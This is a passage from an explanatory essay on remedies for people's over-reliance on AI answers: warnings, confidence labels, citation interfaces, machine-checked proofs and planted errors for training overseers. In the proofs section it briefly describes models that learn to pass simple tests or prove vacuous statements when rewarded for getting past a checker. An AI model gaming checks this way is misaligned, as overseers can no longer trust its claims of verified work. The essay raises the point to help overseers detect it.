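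A third approach is to add the cue that animals already follow to a good option. Street lamps on bridges draw water insects up from the river to lay their eggs on the road. Lamps at the foot of the bridge keep them near the water, where their eggs can survive.

The best remedies reduce both attraction to bad options and avoidance of good ones. The beach lamps that draw turtle hatchlings inland also deter females from beaches that would be good for nesting. Florida's wildlife agency therefore recommended shaded lamps with wavelengths that turtles can't see, and more than 80 coastal municipalities have adopted its advice. Counts of green turtle nests have since risen a hundredfold, although other conservation work contributed. With AI, a remedy that makes people trust every answer less will reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance, so a trial needs to measure both.

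### Making wrong answers less attractive

The simplest remedy is a warning. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared a warning with two more elaborate remedies in an experiment with 400 people in the United States. Each person answered two hard reasoning questions from a law-school admission test and estimated the number of beans or sweets in two jars. They first answered each question alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o, some of it deliberately wrong, and answered again.

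One group saw the advice unaltered. Another saw it with a disclaimer reminding them to verify the information. A third saw it with highlighting on the words the model had generated with the least confidence. The fourth saw the model's reasoning without its final answer, which they had to work out for themselves.

The table covers only cases where people's first answer differed from the advice. For the jars, advice counts as good if it would have improved the person's estimate, and as accepted if the person moved towards it at all.

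| What people saw | Law test: wrong advice accepted | Law test: right advice rejected | Jars: bad advice accepted | Jars: good advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 56% | 34% | 85% | 9% |
| Disclaimer | 44% | 29% | 78% | 9% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 48% | 77% | 7% |
| Final answer removed | 37% | 42% | 57% | 33% |

On the law questions, highlighting and removing the answer both made people accept wrong advice less often. Both also seemed to make people reject right advice more often, though those increases could be chance. With the jars, removing the answer clearly increased rejection (p < .001), perhaps because some people didn't think the sum was worth doing. Those who did engage with the advice took much longer over it.

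Whether such an exchange is worthwhile depends on how reliable the system is. Suppose people initially disagree with 100 pieces of advice on law questions, half of them right. At the rates in the table, highlighting would reduce their mistakes only slightly, from 45 with plain advice to 43. If 90 of the 100 were right, highlighting would increase their mistakes from about 36 to 47.

On the law questions, only the disclaimer seemed to reduce both errors. This is surprising, because the same sentence appeared under every answer and so gave no information about which ones were wrong. It might have prompted people to think harder. But the evidence is weak, because the improvement in people's overall ability to tell right advice from wrong was barely significant (p = .04) and came from one of 36 comparisons and only two questions. The improvement did not clearly appear with the jars. Bo and colleagues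 also point out that people may learn to ignore a warning they see every day.

Other trials of general warnings have been less encouraging. Blanchard and colleagues found that such warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the remedies they reviewed. A notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not significantly change how often medical students took its diagnostic advice. In another experiment, countermeasures against AI-generated misinformation made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of specific false claims.

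More specific warnings look more promising. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which people who learned where an AI system tended to fail became better at spotting its errors and deciding when to rely on it, in three kinds of task. Describing where a system fails can help people tell reliable answers from unreliable ones because it shows them which answers need checking, at least until an update changes the pattern.

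### Making the answers better

Developers can also make the answers more accurate without changing the cue, much as the fishing closures aimed to restore the penguins' food. Blanchard and colleagues mention that, before a user sees an answer, an organisation can let the system look things up in verified documents or have a person review some of its answers. Overseers who accept most polished answers will then make fewer mistakes without changing their behaviour.

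However, people don't always get the full benefit of an accurate system. The same review describes an experiment in which members of the public used leading models to diagnose patients in ten medical scenarios and decide what to do. They did worse than the models alone, and no better than people who used their usual resources. Something in the conversations evidently kept them from benefiting from the models' accuracy. A more accurate model might not have helped them much unless it also changed how they used it.

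### Making the cue honest

If people follow a cue such as stated confidence, developers can try to make it informative. Warren and colleagues tested several ways of displaying confidence and sources with 5,151 American adults who used AI at least once a month. Each person saw a screenshot of one question and one answer, about caring for a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Half of the versions were wrong, some badly. The wrong medical answer gave a starting dose five times too high.

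Some people saw confidence shown below the answer as a label (high or low), a percentage (85% or 30%), or a more prominent bubble with the same information. Others saw source icons, with or without a sentence expressing confidence or doubt, and a control group saw no indicator. None of these designs significantly changed how accurate people thought the answer was.

The level of confidence marked on an answer slightly affected how accurate people thought it was. On a five-point scale, they gave high-confidence answers an average accuracy rating of 3.77 and low-confidence answers 3.62. By coincidence, right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong answers 3.62, so the label influenced people about as much as the truth did.

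Warren and colleagues put high and low labels on right and wrong answers alike, so no participant saw a system whose labels consistently matched correctness. Their results do allow a rough estimate of the effect such labels would have. The effects of the label and of correctness appeared to add together, so a right answer marked "high" would score about 0.3 points more than a wrong one marked "low", compared with 0.15 points when labels carry no information. The AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones would rise from about 0.55 to 0.59. Matching a model's whole explanation to its confidence had a larger effect in the simulation by Steyvers and colleagues, perhaps because it changed the reasons as well as the label.

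People also disagreed about what the labels meant. In interviews with eight AI users, some took "85 percent confident" as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right. One thought that high confidence meant the system had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. Someone who reads it that way could be discouraged from checking even if the percentage is perfectly calibrated.

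The differences between the displays disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct, as one would expect, since they no longer needed a cue. Trust fell furthest when an answer marked as high confidence turned out to be wrong. Developers therefore have some reason to avoid overconfident labels, but only if users find out about the errors.

The experiment measured people's opinions, not how many wrong answers they accepted or right ones they rejected. When Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) tested a more detailed kind of evidence in *PaperTrail*, they found that people's opinions may not match their behaviour. PaperTrail is an interface for asking a language model about scientific papers. It splits each answer into separate claims, matches them to claims and evidence in the papers, and shows which claims have no support and which points the answer left out.

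Twenty-six researchers and engineers at NASA did one task with PaperTrail and another with an ordinary interface that linked to the source passages. In each task, they had about 20 minutes to improve a 300-word AI-written draft about four papers on Mars exploration.

| Measure | Ordinary citations | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (out of 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Similarity of the final text to the AI draft (1 means unchanged) | 0.73 | 0.75 (could be chance) |
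| Confidence in the final text and edits (out of 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 (could be chance) |
| Ease of use | 5.05 | 4.48 |

PaperTrail made the researchers trust the model less, but they kept just as much of its text. Over half of them blamed the time limit, and several complained that the system was slow or the screen cluttered. One said that being short of time had made them rely on the AI more. If time pressure explains the result, a cue that takes time to read may fail where overseers need it most, since many use AI because they are short of time.

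The result doesn't show that PaperTrail failed to catch errors, because the study measured reliance by how little people edited the draft. A researcher who checked a draft, found it accurate and left it alone would count as relying on it completely, and rewriting accurate sentences would lower the measure. With only 26 people, the study could also have missed a modest change in editing. PaperTrail may also overlook some of the claims an overseer should check. In a separate test, its claim-extraction program recovered 62 percent of the reference claims in one collection of scientific texts and 88 percent in another.

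### Proofs that a computer can check

For some kinds of work, an AI system can supply evidence that is almost impossible to produce unless the answer is right. The best example is a machine-checked proof. Someone first writes a precise claim in a formal language, such as the claim that a program returns the largest number in every list. A model then writes a proof, and a separate program, the proof checker, tests every step. If the checker accepts the proof, the claim follows from the stated assumptions.

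In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) explains that proof checking suits language models because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again, so it doesn't matter if the model makes things up. The checker is a small program that people have verified, so it is very hard to slip a false proof past it. A checked proof can therefore take little effort to produce and still be informative, like a thermometer's reading.

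Formal software verification now takes much less effort than it used to. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), which would take almost six years to read at one line per second, day and night. Nobody has to read them, because a proof checker has already verified them.

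An overseer who relies on a proof still has to read the statement it proves. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs about 239 test programs that feed input to the libraries. The proofs show that no input under 64 megabytes will make a program crash, misuse memory or fail one of its built-in checks, assuming a mathematical model of one type of processor and of the Linux operating system. This is a strong guarantee against a common source of security flaws, but it doesn't establish that the libraries do their job, since a library that turned every photograph into a blank image could also satisfy it.

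Confirming that a proof is about the right thing can be much easier in mathematics. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a proof of 13 million lines that Claude wrote in 11 days. The theorem takes one line to state: no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. A mathematician can compare the formal statement with this sentence and leave the rest to the proof checker.

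Formal statements about software are often longer, and a model may write them too. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, give the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list but always returns 0. If the formal statement requires only that the result is not negative, the checker will accept the program. They found a similar fault in an early version of their own system.

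Vempaty and colleagues also measured how little "verified" can mean. They had Claude Opus 4.7 write programs for 164 simple problems, ten times each, using a method published by other researchers. The checker accepted 99.1 percent of the programs. But 94.7 percent of the accepted programs contained no statement about what the result should be, so the checker had confirmed only more basic properties, such as that the program would eventually stop. Only 1.9 percent had a guarantee that referred to a separate description of the task, though a few of the rest may still have had useful guarantees written another way. Vempaty and colleagues criticise the practice of summarising such results by the share that the checker accepts, not the method itself, which relied on running the programs on examples.

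Their own system requires every guarantee to refer to a description of the task. Even so, 11 percent of its verified programs failed hidden tests on one set of problems and 15 percent on another. The most likely reason is that the description did not capture the problem's requirements, although errors in the tests or in the translation between programming languages could also explain the failures.

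The label "verified" can therefore stop being a sign of reliability, just as fluency did. If developers rewarded models for getting programs past the checker, the models could learn to prove weaker statements, as the model in Wen and colleagues' experiment learned to pass simple tests. Overseers can guard against this by reading the statement that was proved, which is usually far shorter than the proof, and by checking that it rules out a few wrong results.

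Most of what people ask of AI systems can't be proved correct in this way. An editor, for example, has no formal language for stating that a summary is faithful to a report. The nearest equivalent may be a cue that people can test quickly. For instance, curl's maintainers ask people who report a flaw for a small program that triggers it.

### Known answers and first guesses

Overseers also need feedback on how well they are judging. An employer could provide it by mixing items with known answers into the overseers' work. In airport security, for example, software can insert the image of a weapon into an X-ray of an ordinary bag, then show the screener whether they caught it.

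Planted errors could help the editor who checks ten AI summaries a day learn much faster. At the rates assumed earlier, the editor would take about a year to hear about 25 real errors. If a colleague added one summary a day with a planted error and revealed it afterwards, the editor would learn of 25 more in five working weeks. Planted errors would also turn up in summaries the editor would normally accept without checking, which would correct the bias from checking only answers that look doubtful.

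The planted errors would have to resemble real ones. If they all appeared in clumsy summaries, the editor would learn to trust polish even more. Planting errors would also make them more common. If 5 percent of summaries had real errors, adding one bad summary to every ten would raise the share with errors to about 14 percent, and the editor might become too suspicious of the genuine summaries. Feedback on correct summaries would help prevent this.

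Li and Steyvers' participants learned quickly from feedback, but a single session can't show whether such training would still help a month later.

Another remedy is to make people give their own answer before they see the AI's. They can then compare the two, however well the AI's is written. Bo and colleagues used this procedure because they thought that people who see the advice straight away might rely on it too much. Since all their participants answered first, the experiment can't show how much doing so helps.

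It does show that answering before seeing the advice isn't enough. When the AI's advice was wrong and differed from their own answer, people who got plain advice on the law questions switched to it 56 percent of the time. Across all the groups, people got 36 percent of these questions right alone and 46 percent after seeing the advice. They would have got 50 percent right by always following it, and 62 percent if they had picked the right answer whenever either they or the AI had it. The players in the chess experiment also chose a move before they saw the AI's, and most still followed the AI when it became unreliable.

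How much time answering first adds depends on the task. On the law questions, people spent more than half of their total time answering alone, though some of that went on reading the question, which they would have had to do anyway. With the jars, people spent longer considering the advice than making their first estimate. For the editor, answering first would take too long, because it would mean reading and summarising all 90 pages of the report before looking at the AI's summary.
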